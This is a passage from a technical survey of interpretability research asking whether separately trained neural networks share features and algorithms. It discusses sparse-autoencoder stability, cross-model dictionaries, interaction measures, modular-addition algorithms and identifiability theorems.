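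Automatically generated descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tor". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, for example to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones.

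But the unstable features were more than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features explained almost as much of another SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own main directions did. The SAEs had therefore found much the same region of the activation space and divided it up differently, like the two sets of axes above. That region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, though, so subspaces of that size would overlap considerably even by chance. The stronger evidence is that the two sets of directions also explained similar amounts when the researchers used only a few directions from each.

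A simulation confirmed that this could happen. It used activations generated from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in AlexNet, where groups of units recurred more reliably than the individual units in them.

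More training doesn't fully solve the problem. Between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell and then levelled off at about 8%. A proof by Ghosh and colleagues suggests why. It shows that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as the data grow, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If several sets of directions fit a region equally well, extra data won't determine which set an SAE learns.

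Changing the type of SAE can make its features more stable, but the SAE then explains less of the variance in the network's activations. An older type, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of fixing how many are active, had only 0.3% unstable features, with about as many active at once as in TopK. It explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, against 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as the originals.

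They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the features were stable across seeds, although an automatic test often rated the features as interpretable. Stability therefore measures something that the interpretability test does not.

### Comparing the features of two networks

Matching features between two networks is harder because their activations have different coordinates, so the cosine similarity between feature directions is normally meaningless. Researchers instead run both networks on the same text and compare when the features are active. They also need to allow for disagreement between SAEs trained on the same network. If two such SAEs share only 42% of their features, 40% between two networks would be close to the most anyone could expect.

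Borobia and colleagues' study shows how the two kinds of disagreement can be confused. They compared SAEs on intact language models with SAEs on pruned versions, in which they had set some weights to zero. A pruned model keeps nearly the same coordinates as the original, so comparing directions makes some sense here. After light pruning, 50% to 80% of the features matched, far more than the 1.1% to 3.9% between two SAEs on the same model. Borobia and colleagues take this as evidence that most features survive pruning.

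A shared starting point may better explain the matches. Borobia and colleagues appear to have used seed 0 for both SAEs, so both started with the same directions, and many features may have barely moved during the short training. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about a public collection of SAEs that all have one seed. A shared starting point would also explain Borobia and colleagues' most surprising result, that rare features survived best. When they removed 30% of the weights from one Gemma model, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features matched, against 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. A TopK SAE mainly adjusts active features, so rare features would stay closest to where they started.

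Training one dictionary for several networks avoids having to match features between them. A crosscoder, the best-known example, has a single list of features, each with its own direction in every network. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find what further training changed in a model, by looking for features that only one version of the model uses.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with roughly a billion weights. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first lined up stretches of tokens that decode to the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. During training, the features active in one model must also reconstruct the activations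 of the other three. Half the time, a single randomly chosen model determines which features are active, so that the dictionary also works for one model alone.

Used this way, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in a model's activations, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model and 57.4% for a crosscoder. A shared feature's activations in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of features that were trained separately and then matched. So at least some of the mismatch between separate dictionaries comes from training them separately, rather than from differences between the models.

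The features of one model explained 74.9% of the variance in another. For all twelve combinations, they explained more than the best linear map between the models' raw activations, which is expected if the models encode similar features differently. But the test design made this somewhat easier, because all four models jointly determined which features were active, and the researchers scaled the features' strength to suit the receiving model.

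Selecting features jointly across models can make agreement look better than it is. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when features were selected jointly across all four models. SharedSAE had higher correlations when they were selected separately for each model, and SPARC then explained only 25% of the variance in Gemma's activations.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a different approach, which converts each model's activations to a common space and then trains one SAE there. The SAE was trained on four models, Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, and left between 13.2% and 14.5% of their variance unexplained. For OLMo, which was not used in training, it left only 10.6%. These percentages apply to the common space, so they exclude any loss from the conversion. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the models, the shared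 SAE retained between 93.8% and 98.8% of the usefulness of separate SAEs.

Both experiments used models that differ in architecture and training data, so the models should agree less than two networks that differ only in random seed. However, a shared dictionary has limited space, and training favours features that help to reconstruct several models, so a feature found in only one may be left out. High reconstruction scores show that the models have a great deal in common, but a shared dictionary is a poor way to count the features unique to each model.

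## Do the networks reach their answers by the same steps?

Two networks can detect the same features and still combine them differently. Researchers can study this by hiding parts of an input and seeing how the output changes. Quanshi Zhang, who worked with Liang on knowledge consistency, later took this approach with his group. They describe a network's knowledge as a list of interactions, which are effects on the output that appear only when certain parts of the input are present together.

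### Measuring an interaction

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example of "green hand", an expression for a beginner. Neither word means "beginner" by itself. Suppose a network gives that meaning a score v, and we can mask a word by replacing it with a neutral value:

| Visible words | Score v | Effect of this combination |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
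| green | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| hand | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| green, hand | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The interaction between the two words is the part of the score that they produce only together:

I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(none) = 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.4

We add v(none) because subtracting both single-word scores removes it once too often. The four effects add up to 3.0, the score for the whole phrase. For any set S of input parts, the formula is

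I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of parts in S. Zhang's group calls this number the order of the interaction, which has nothing to do with Liang and colleagues' order of consistency. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, and each extra word doubles the number. Researchers therefore usually pick about ten words or image patches and leave the rest of the input visible. Li and Zhang found that only about 20 to 80 interactions per input were salient, meaning at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

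Two networks can be compared this way without matching their layers or units, because the masks apply to the input and the score comes from the output. The combination of "green" and "hand" therefore means the same thing for any network.

For the same reason, interactions provide little information about the steps between input and output. The two XOR networks described earlier both output 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible input pairs. If zero counts as masked, each input has an effect of 1 by itself, and their interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 in both networks, even though one network compares its inputs and the other counts them. Matching interactions are much stronger evidence than matching accuracy, but only about the networks' outputs.

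In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) extended the method to intermediate layers by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations and computing the interactions in the classifier's output. In most networks, the early and middle layers already had most of the interactions that the final output used, along with many that it did not. The later layers mainly removed the unused ones. This roughly shows the order in which a network builds its answer, but only for what a linear classifier can extract.

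### Interactions in different networks

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Some pairs differed only in their starting weights, and others also had different architectures. They measured what share of one network's strongest interactions were also salient in the other. The share ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and it rose as they restricted the comparison to stronger interactions. For random sets of interactions, it was usually below 0.05.

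That baseline is probably too low, because networks tend to have stronger interactions among a few parts of the input than among many. Suppose two networks each have 40 salient interactions, all involving one or two of ten words. There are only 55 such combinations, so two random choices of 40 would have 73% in common on average. Random choices from all 1,024 subsets would have only 4% in common. It would have been fairer to draw random interactions involving the same numbers of parts as the real ones.

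*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) identified another problem, which is that an output can be divided between two kinds of interaction in many ways. The formula above measures AND interactions, which need every part to be present. The group also uses OR interactions, which need only one. For example, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to make a film review negative. Many divisions into an AND part and an OR part reproduce the output exactly, and the researcher has to choose one. With a single word, the choice is arbitrary, because "all of these words are present" and "any of these words is present" mean the same thing.

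The usual rule is to choose the division with the smallest total strength of all interactions, which favours a short list. Chen and colleagues applied this rule to the same BERT model twice, starting from different random divisions, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. They summarise the result as an overlap of only 21%, but that is the highest of four figures:

| Model | AND interactions in both lists | OR interactions in both lists |
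|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

With ten words, two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 10%, so the lowest figure is barely better than chance. The lists may be too long. If BERT has as few strong interactions as Li and Zhang's networks, much of each list consists of weak effects whose ranking is unstable. Whatever the cause, when lists from the same network differ this much, a low overlap between two networks is little evidence that they work differently. Sparse autoencoders also give inconsistent results for a single network.

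### A method that rewards agreement

To solve this problem, Chen and colleagues extract the interactions of several networks jointly. For each combination of words, they take the strongest effect in any of the networks, then minimise the sum of these maximums. They also add a smaller penalty, weighted by α, on the total strength of all interactions.

Suppose "boring" has an effect of 2 in each of two networks. If the method labels it an AND interaction in both, the maximums add up to 2. If it labels it AND in one network and OR in the other, they add up to 4. Joint extraction favors the lower sum, so it gives the effect the same label in both networks, which is sensible because the effect is the same.

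The experiments compared three pairs of networks: BERT-base and BERT-large on film reviews, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on predicting the next word, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on recognising the handwritten digit 3. In all three pairs, the networks shared more of their low-order interactions than of their high-order ones. Extracting interactions from both networks jointly also revealed more shared interactions than extracting them separately. For one film-review sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under joint extraction and 16 under separate extraction.

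But a method that rewards shared interactions will find more of them, whether or not the networks are alike. If two networks score the same masked sentence 3 and 1, we can divide these scores into 1 + 2 and 1 + 0, with the AND part first. The AND parts now match, and only the OR parts differ. Doing this for every masked sentence would make the AND interactions of any two networks identical. The penalty on OR interactions discourages such an extreme division, but milder ones could still raise the overlap. Chen and colleagues also assume that well-trained networks have similar divisions, and they limit how far each network's division can differ from a common one.

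Their test of α shows that the result depends on the objective. The overlap fell as they gave more weight to the ordinary penalty, which doesn't reward sharing. They take this as evidence that the joint objective works, and it does find valid descriptions of both networks that have more in common. But the test doesn't show how much of that agreement comes from the networks rather than from the objective.

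Applying joint extraction to networks that should have little in common would help answer this question. Researchers could pair a trained network with an untrained one, or with one trained for a different task. They could also pair one network's scores for a sentence with another network's scores for an unrelated sentence, much as Gröger and colleagues shuffled inputs to find the chance level of CKA. Sharing would be evidence of common knowledge only if it exceeded these baselines.

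The group's later papers only partly address the problem. Cheng and colleagues extracted interactions separately from each network, for several image classifiers and several language models. Low-order interactions still overlapped more than high-order ones, so joint extraction did not create that pattern. They also note that ten words form 45 pairs and also 45 groups of eight, so the number of possible combinations cannot explain the difference.

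The number of salient combinations might explain it, though. If two networks each have 30 salient pairs, chosen at random, they will share about 20, or half of all the pairs salient in either network. If each has three salient groups of eight, the expected overlap is about 3%. High-order interactions are also harder to measure, so small irregularities in the outputs could make two networks appear to disagree on complex combinations. An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, and independent noise in those outputs accumulates. Chen and colleagues show that if the noise in each output has variance σ², the interaction's noise has variance 2^k·σ², which is 4σ² for a pair and 256σ² for a group of eight.

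He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also describe extracting each network's interactions separately. They count an interaction as shared only if it is salient in both networks and pushes their outputs in the same direction. This definition is stricter than Chen and colleagues' and avoids rewarding agreement.

Zhang, Ren and Lou returned to joint extraction in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), comparing Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Sharing was highest for interactions of one or two words. They required the effects to have the same sign, but they tested only cases where both models gave the highest probability to the same next word, which favours agreement. They report no comparison with an untrained network or one trained for another task.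 *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) also uses Chen and colleagues' method, to compare a network with a pruned version of itself.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of a set of small photographs. The networks shared more than 70% of the strength of their first-order interactions and about 33% for sixth-order ones. This is a good test of consistency because the networks had the same task and no training images in common. But Zhang and colleagues identified shared interactions in the same way as for the language models, so the percentages need the same controls.

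### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can work out most of the algorithm from the weights. A common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes two algorithms for this task, and both begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

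The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, so it has to multiply these numbers to add the angles.

The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two positions. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1, which also doubles to 2. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the network only has to identify the line, not which side of the centre the midpoint is on. That takes an absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute. Opposite numbers such as 10 and 4 have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line, so the network needs several circles with the numbers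 in different arrangements.

Each arrangement has a frequency, which is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. These networks typically use a few frequencies. Changing the training settings can change which algorithm a network learns, and a single network can use both.

Evidence from related tasks was also mixed. Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that satisfies certain axioms. Carrying out one reordering of a list after another is also a group operation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, recounts the dispute over how networks learn such tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks solve all of them by turning the elements into matrices and multiplying them, a generalisation of the clock algorithm. Stander and colleagues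 then examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different method, based on sorting the elements into subsets called cosets.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which also uses cosets. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the sum 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so on a 12-hour clock the answer must be in the coset {2, 5, 8, 11}. The sum also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be in the coset {2, 6, 10}. The answer is therefore 2, the only number in both cosets.

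This doesn't work exactly for a prime number such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues show that a neuron following a sine wave instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together when you go round the circle in steps of a certain size. Neurons with the same frequency pick out approximate cosets containing the answer, and combining several frequencies narrows down the answer.

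They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. For example, suppose the frequencies are random and we want at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% lower than the right one. Their bound gives five frequencies for a clock with 59 numbers and nine for one with 5,900.

Experiments on simple feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers, including the versions that learn the clock and the pizza, support this account. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. In many of the networks, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula than the first. When there were 66 numbers, a total that does have smaller factors, networks preferred the frequencies that give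 exact cosets.

Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the numbers do not fit the pattern. They use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or 29 for addition modulo 59. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They also conjecture that approximate cosets explain other group operations, but their own experiments covered only modular addition, and for reorderings they rely on Stander and colleagues' results.

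Whether the dispute is settled depends on what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. At that level, their evidence for a common algorithm is good. Their description is specific enough to test, and it correctly predicted how the number of frequencies grows. But the clock multiplies where the pizza takes an absolute value, and someone who wants to edit a network or predict which weights matter needs to know which of the two it uses.

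### Testing for equivalence without knowing the algorithm

Working out a large network's algorithm by hand is rarely practical, so Sun and Toneva designed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. They define two interpretations, or descriptions of an algorithm, as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so the test, called Congruity, uses a sample:

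1. Find the parts of each network that do not affect its performance on the task.
2. Change or remove some of those parts to make a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
3. Check whether the original's activations are closer, up to a linear map, to those of its own variant or to those of the other network.
4. Do this for both networks, and repeat with new variants.

If both networks use the same algorithm, each network's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a congruity of about 1. If they use different algorithms, its own variant should nearly always be closer, which gives a congruity near 0. For example, 20 rounds with two comparisons each make 40 comparisons. Congruity would be 0.9 if the networks' own variants were closer in 22 of them, and 0.1 if they were closer in 38.

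Sun and Toneva first tried this on their transformers for checking whether a list contains each of ten numbers exactly once. They had written six algorithms directly into the weights and made 100 variants of each, so they knew which networks shared an algorithm. Congruity was high between networks that did. Between networks with different algorithms, it averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. The test therefore also gives some indication of how different two algorithms are.

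Sun and Toneva then applied it to the sentence about John and Mary, which GPT-2 and Pythia models complete using different circuits. Average Congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Scores within a family were high even between models of different sizes, so an explanation of a 160-million-weight Pythia might also apply to one with 2.8 billion. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they are not sure why.

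The result for GPT-2 and Pythia is encouraging, but the two families had different training data, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to this task. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. If Congruity were low there too, the test would be detecting differences between the families rather than between their algorithms.

The comparison also depends on how much the variants change a network's activations. If the changes barely affect the activations, a network will always be closest to its own variant, so any two networks will seem to use different algorithms. With very large changes, the activations may no longer distinguish one algorithm from another. Sun and Toneva's theory reflects this second problem, since their guarantee weakens when variants of the same network differ greatly from one another.

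They did not test trained networks that differ only in random seed. Testing such networks would avoid the confusion between families and algorithms. Modular addition would be a natural place to start because researchers can check whether each network has learned the clock or the pizza algorithm.

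## Why do networks trained on the same task agree or differ inside?

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives part of the answer by studying a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has two layers and no nonlinear function, so it computes y = W₂W₁x, with hidden activations h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

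Suppose the task is to reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both weight matrices are the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The hidden activations for the two inputs are then at right angles. Now replace the first matrix with Q, which has rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and the second with Q⁻¹, which has rows (1, −9) and (0, 10). The hidden activations become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the second layer still turns them back into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two networks compute the same function even though they differ greatly in how similar the two inputs' hidden activations are.

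### Solutions that fix the geometry

Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that lets such a network solve a task, and compared four groups of these solutions. X is the table of training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Type of solution | What it minimises, besides the error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly free |
| Least squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Nearly free |
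| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

"Fixed" means the training data determine the dot product between the hidden activations of any two inputs, although a rotation can still mix the individual units. In the example, the squared norm is 4 for the identity weights, the lowest possible, and 183.8 for the altered weights.

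The first two groups allow very different hidden activations. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights for which the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. With the minimum representation norm, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations, whereas with the minimum weight norm, the geometry reflected both the hierarchy and the inputs. Two networks can therefore each have a fixed geometry and still disagree if they minimize different norms.

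Braun and colleagues then looked for requirements that would favour a fixed geometry. Good generalisation does not, because the error on new inputs depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Robustness to input noise doesn't either, because the noise adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which is the same for both networks in the example.

Suitably scaled noise in the weights, by contrast, adds an error equal to a constant plus a term proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this error. In the example, the term is 46 times larger for the altered weights, because the second layer has to magnify a tiny difference between the hidden activations and magnifies any error along with it.

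Simulations with ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits gave similar results. The researchers rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 images to look like a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also made changes that preserved the function exactly, such as rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing weight. None of these changes affected test error by itself, but the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy. Duplicating units did less harm because the duplicates' errors partly average out.

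Theiss and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They proved that all the symmetries they considered affect the activations by adding, duplicating or scaling features. Wider networks have more spare units, which allow more of these changes, so their geometry is less constrained. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm again gives a unique geometry, in which each feature is weighted in proportion to its contribution to the output.

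These results suggest that networks agree partly because of the training method. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours small norms, and many researchers think gradient descent has a similar bias even without a penalty. Braun and colleagues' theory covers all solutions, however training reaches them, so it does not establish how strong that bias is.

One way to test for such a preference is to penalise the usual solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new recurrent network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The new networks still solved the tasks, but with different geometry and dynamics, and some did better in difficult conditions outside the training range. Training therefore favoured the usual solution even though the tasks did not require it. *Charting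 and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that even ordinary training can produce qualitatively different solutions in recurrent networks with identical settings.

Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, which is much like Liang and colleagues' order-0 reconstruction. Prediction accuracy depended more on the type of solution the networks had learned than on whether they computed the same function. It was lowest when the target network retained information irrelevant to the task and the source network had discarded it. A large inconsistent component in Liang and colleagues' method may therefore contain a lot of information that neither network needs.

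### When equal outputs imply equal knowledge

The two hidden layers in the first example have very different geometry, but each is a linear transformation of the other. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for many classifiers and language models, if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last hidden layers must be linear transformations of each other.

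The theorem covers networks in which the probability of label y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden layer's activations and g(y) is a list of weights for that label. For two labels A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x)

If two networks give the same probabilities, this number is the same in both. Each pair of labels therefore gives one linear equation relating the networks' activations. With M units, M independent equations determine the activations.

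For example, two networks might each have two units and three labels, A, B and C. In the first network, g(A) − g(C) = (1, 0) and g(B) − g(C) = (0, 1), so an image with activations (2, 1) has log ratios of 2 and 1. In the second network, the differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1). To give the same log ratios, its activations must add up to 2 and differ by 1, so they are (1.5, 0.5). In general, an image with activations (a, b) in the first network has activations ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2) in the second, which is a linear map.

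The proof needs at least M + 1 labels, and their weights must differ in enough independent directions. Language models have enough labels. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 units in the last layer. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has too few, with ten classes for 512 units. Equal outputs then give only nine equations, which leaves the rest of the layer unconstrained. That may be why Kornblith and colleagues found only about ten shared high-variance directions just before the output of their CIFAR-10 networks.

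Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when outputs are only nearly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. They constructed pairs of networks with almost no KL divergence whose last layers are far from linearly related. As they made the label weights larger, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the layers never rose above 0.001.

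Two networks can have a small KL divergence between their outputs and still represent an image differently, because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9998. One gives "dog" 0.00019 and "truck" 0.00001, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.0005, although one network makes "dog" 19 times as likely as "truck" and the other makes "truck" 19 times as likely as "dog". The last layer has to encode that ratio, so its representation of the image can be quite different in the two networks.

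Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar layers in practice. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer, which makes the activations easy to plot. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. Test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply equal knowledge, but weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, which is large.

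The guarantee returns if we compare outputs more strictly, using logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that if two networks' logits are close enough, their last layers must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no label's probability is too near zero, and even then the bound is loose. If every probability is at least 0.001 and the KL divergence is 0.0001, the bound still allows a squared logit distance of up to 19.

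All these theorems are about the last hidden layer, but Liang and colleagues mostly compared earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to intermediate layers in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They assume that the two networks' outputs match and that the later layers roughly preserve distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. The intermediate layers must then match up to a rotation or reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The match is exact when L is 0, and the square root rises to 0.46 when L is 0.1 and 1.73 when L is 1.

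Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test. It seems unlikely to hold closely in a classifier, whose later layers bring images of the same class together and separate images of different classes. But they found that the match improved as predicted in small networks where they could control L. For two seeds of Pythia-160M, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the layer's activations, and the best rotation left 15%. For two ResNet-18s, the errors were 18% and 21%.

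### Do hard tasks force agreement?

Some researchers argue that agreement is close to inevitable if the task is hard enough. They reason that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve it are more likely to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this argument into theorems about ReLU and softplus networks.

According to the first theorem, if two networks' activations are linearly related in two adjacent layers, the individual units that the task uses must also match. The theorem relies on the bend in a ReLU's output where its input crosses zero. Suppose a unit in one network computes ReLU(x), which bends at x = 0, and a unit in the other computes ReLU(x − 1), which bends at x = 1. A linear map cannot move a bend, so if the next layers are linearly related, the bends must be in the same places and the units must correspond.

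Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units a layer needs for a network of a given architecture to solve it. If a layer has 512 units and the task needs at least 128, the theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of the units match.

The second theorem starts from the last layer being compared. If the two networks are linearly related there, then the layer before it must match unit by unit, and so must the layer before that, back through the network. This requires several assumptions:

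- The networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units.
- The weights do not fall into a small set of exceptional cases in which different layers happen to produce the same result.
- In the version that allows for errors, the connections between layers do not erase any direction of variation.

A proof that the exceptions are rare among all possible weights doesn't show that training avoids them. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think training favours them, but they leave the question open. The guarantee also weakens with distance from the output. If a mismatch can double with each step back, the squared error in the bound grows by a factor of 1,024 over five steps.

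The two XOR networks described earlier show how much the inputs matter. Each has only two units, the minimum for the task, yet they have no unit in common, because four isolated inputs barely constrain the networks.

Minimality is the most doubtful assumption. It excludes the duplicated and unused units that gave Braun and colleagues' networks so much freedom to differ inside. Yamins and Nayebi argue that trained networks probably use a moderate or large share of their units, partly because language models keep improving as they grow. But this improvement shows only that some of the added units are useful, and nobody has yet measured how few units a realistic task requires.

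The evidence on individual units doesn't fit the strongest form of the theory. In transformers, the theory predicts matching units inside the feed-forward layers, but not in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues searched those feed-forward layers and found that only 1% to 4% of neurons were universal. Thobani and colleagues' "zippering" pattern, which Yamins and Nayebi set out to explain, raises a similar problem. If every unit had an exact counterpart, the layers would still match after the nonlinear function, which acts on each unit separately, but the linear match became noticeably worse there. Either real networks are not minimal, or their outputs are not close enough for the theorems to apply.

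A weaker version of the idea has some support. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds, although their weights became more different.

### Following seeds through training

Experiments that follow several seeds show that agreement can fall while performance improves. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of Pythia models in each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At a series of checkpoints, they calculated the KL divergence between the seeds' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of text. They found four phases:

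1. Until about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability, and the divergence barely changed.
2. From step 16 to 256, the seeds became much more alike as they learned how common each token is, regardless of context.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they rapidly diverged as they began to use context.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

The models' average prediction error fell throughout. In the third phase, models trained from different seeds were therefore getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from one another. The fourth phase began around when induction heads form. These attention heads help a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text.

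Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged, and ended about as far apart as they had started. They could still have learned something in common, because untrained models agree trivially when they all give nearly uniform predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rising learning rate may have influenced the early phases.

The study measured predictions, not activations, and a low KL divergence is weak evidence about the hidden layers. Two other studies examined the internals of language models and reached different conclusions. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped how strongly each attention head in a small two-layer model affects the prediction of different kinds of token. The maps developed in very similar ways across four seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plotted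 the activations of one layer at ten points in training. Different seeds produced markedly different maps early on, and the differences persisted.

These results need not conflict. Wang, Baker and colleagues mapped the heads' influence on predictions, whereas the later study mapped activations. Two models can use their heads in similar ways while arranging their activations differently. Both comparisons also rely mainly on how low-dimensional plots look, so it is hard to say how large the similarities or differences are.

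### Does the order of training leave a trace?

Disagreement can also come from sources other than random seeds. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether learning order can have a lasting effect. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

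Mutlu counted two networks as performing equally if both had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 steps of this shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs met that criterion. The two networks in each of these matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of the test images. Their internal difference, which Mutlu measured as one minus the average CKA of two layers, averaged 0.139, so their CKA was about 0.86.

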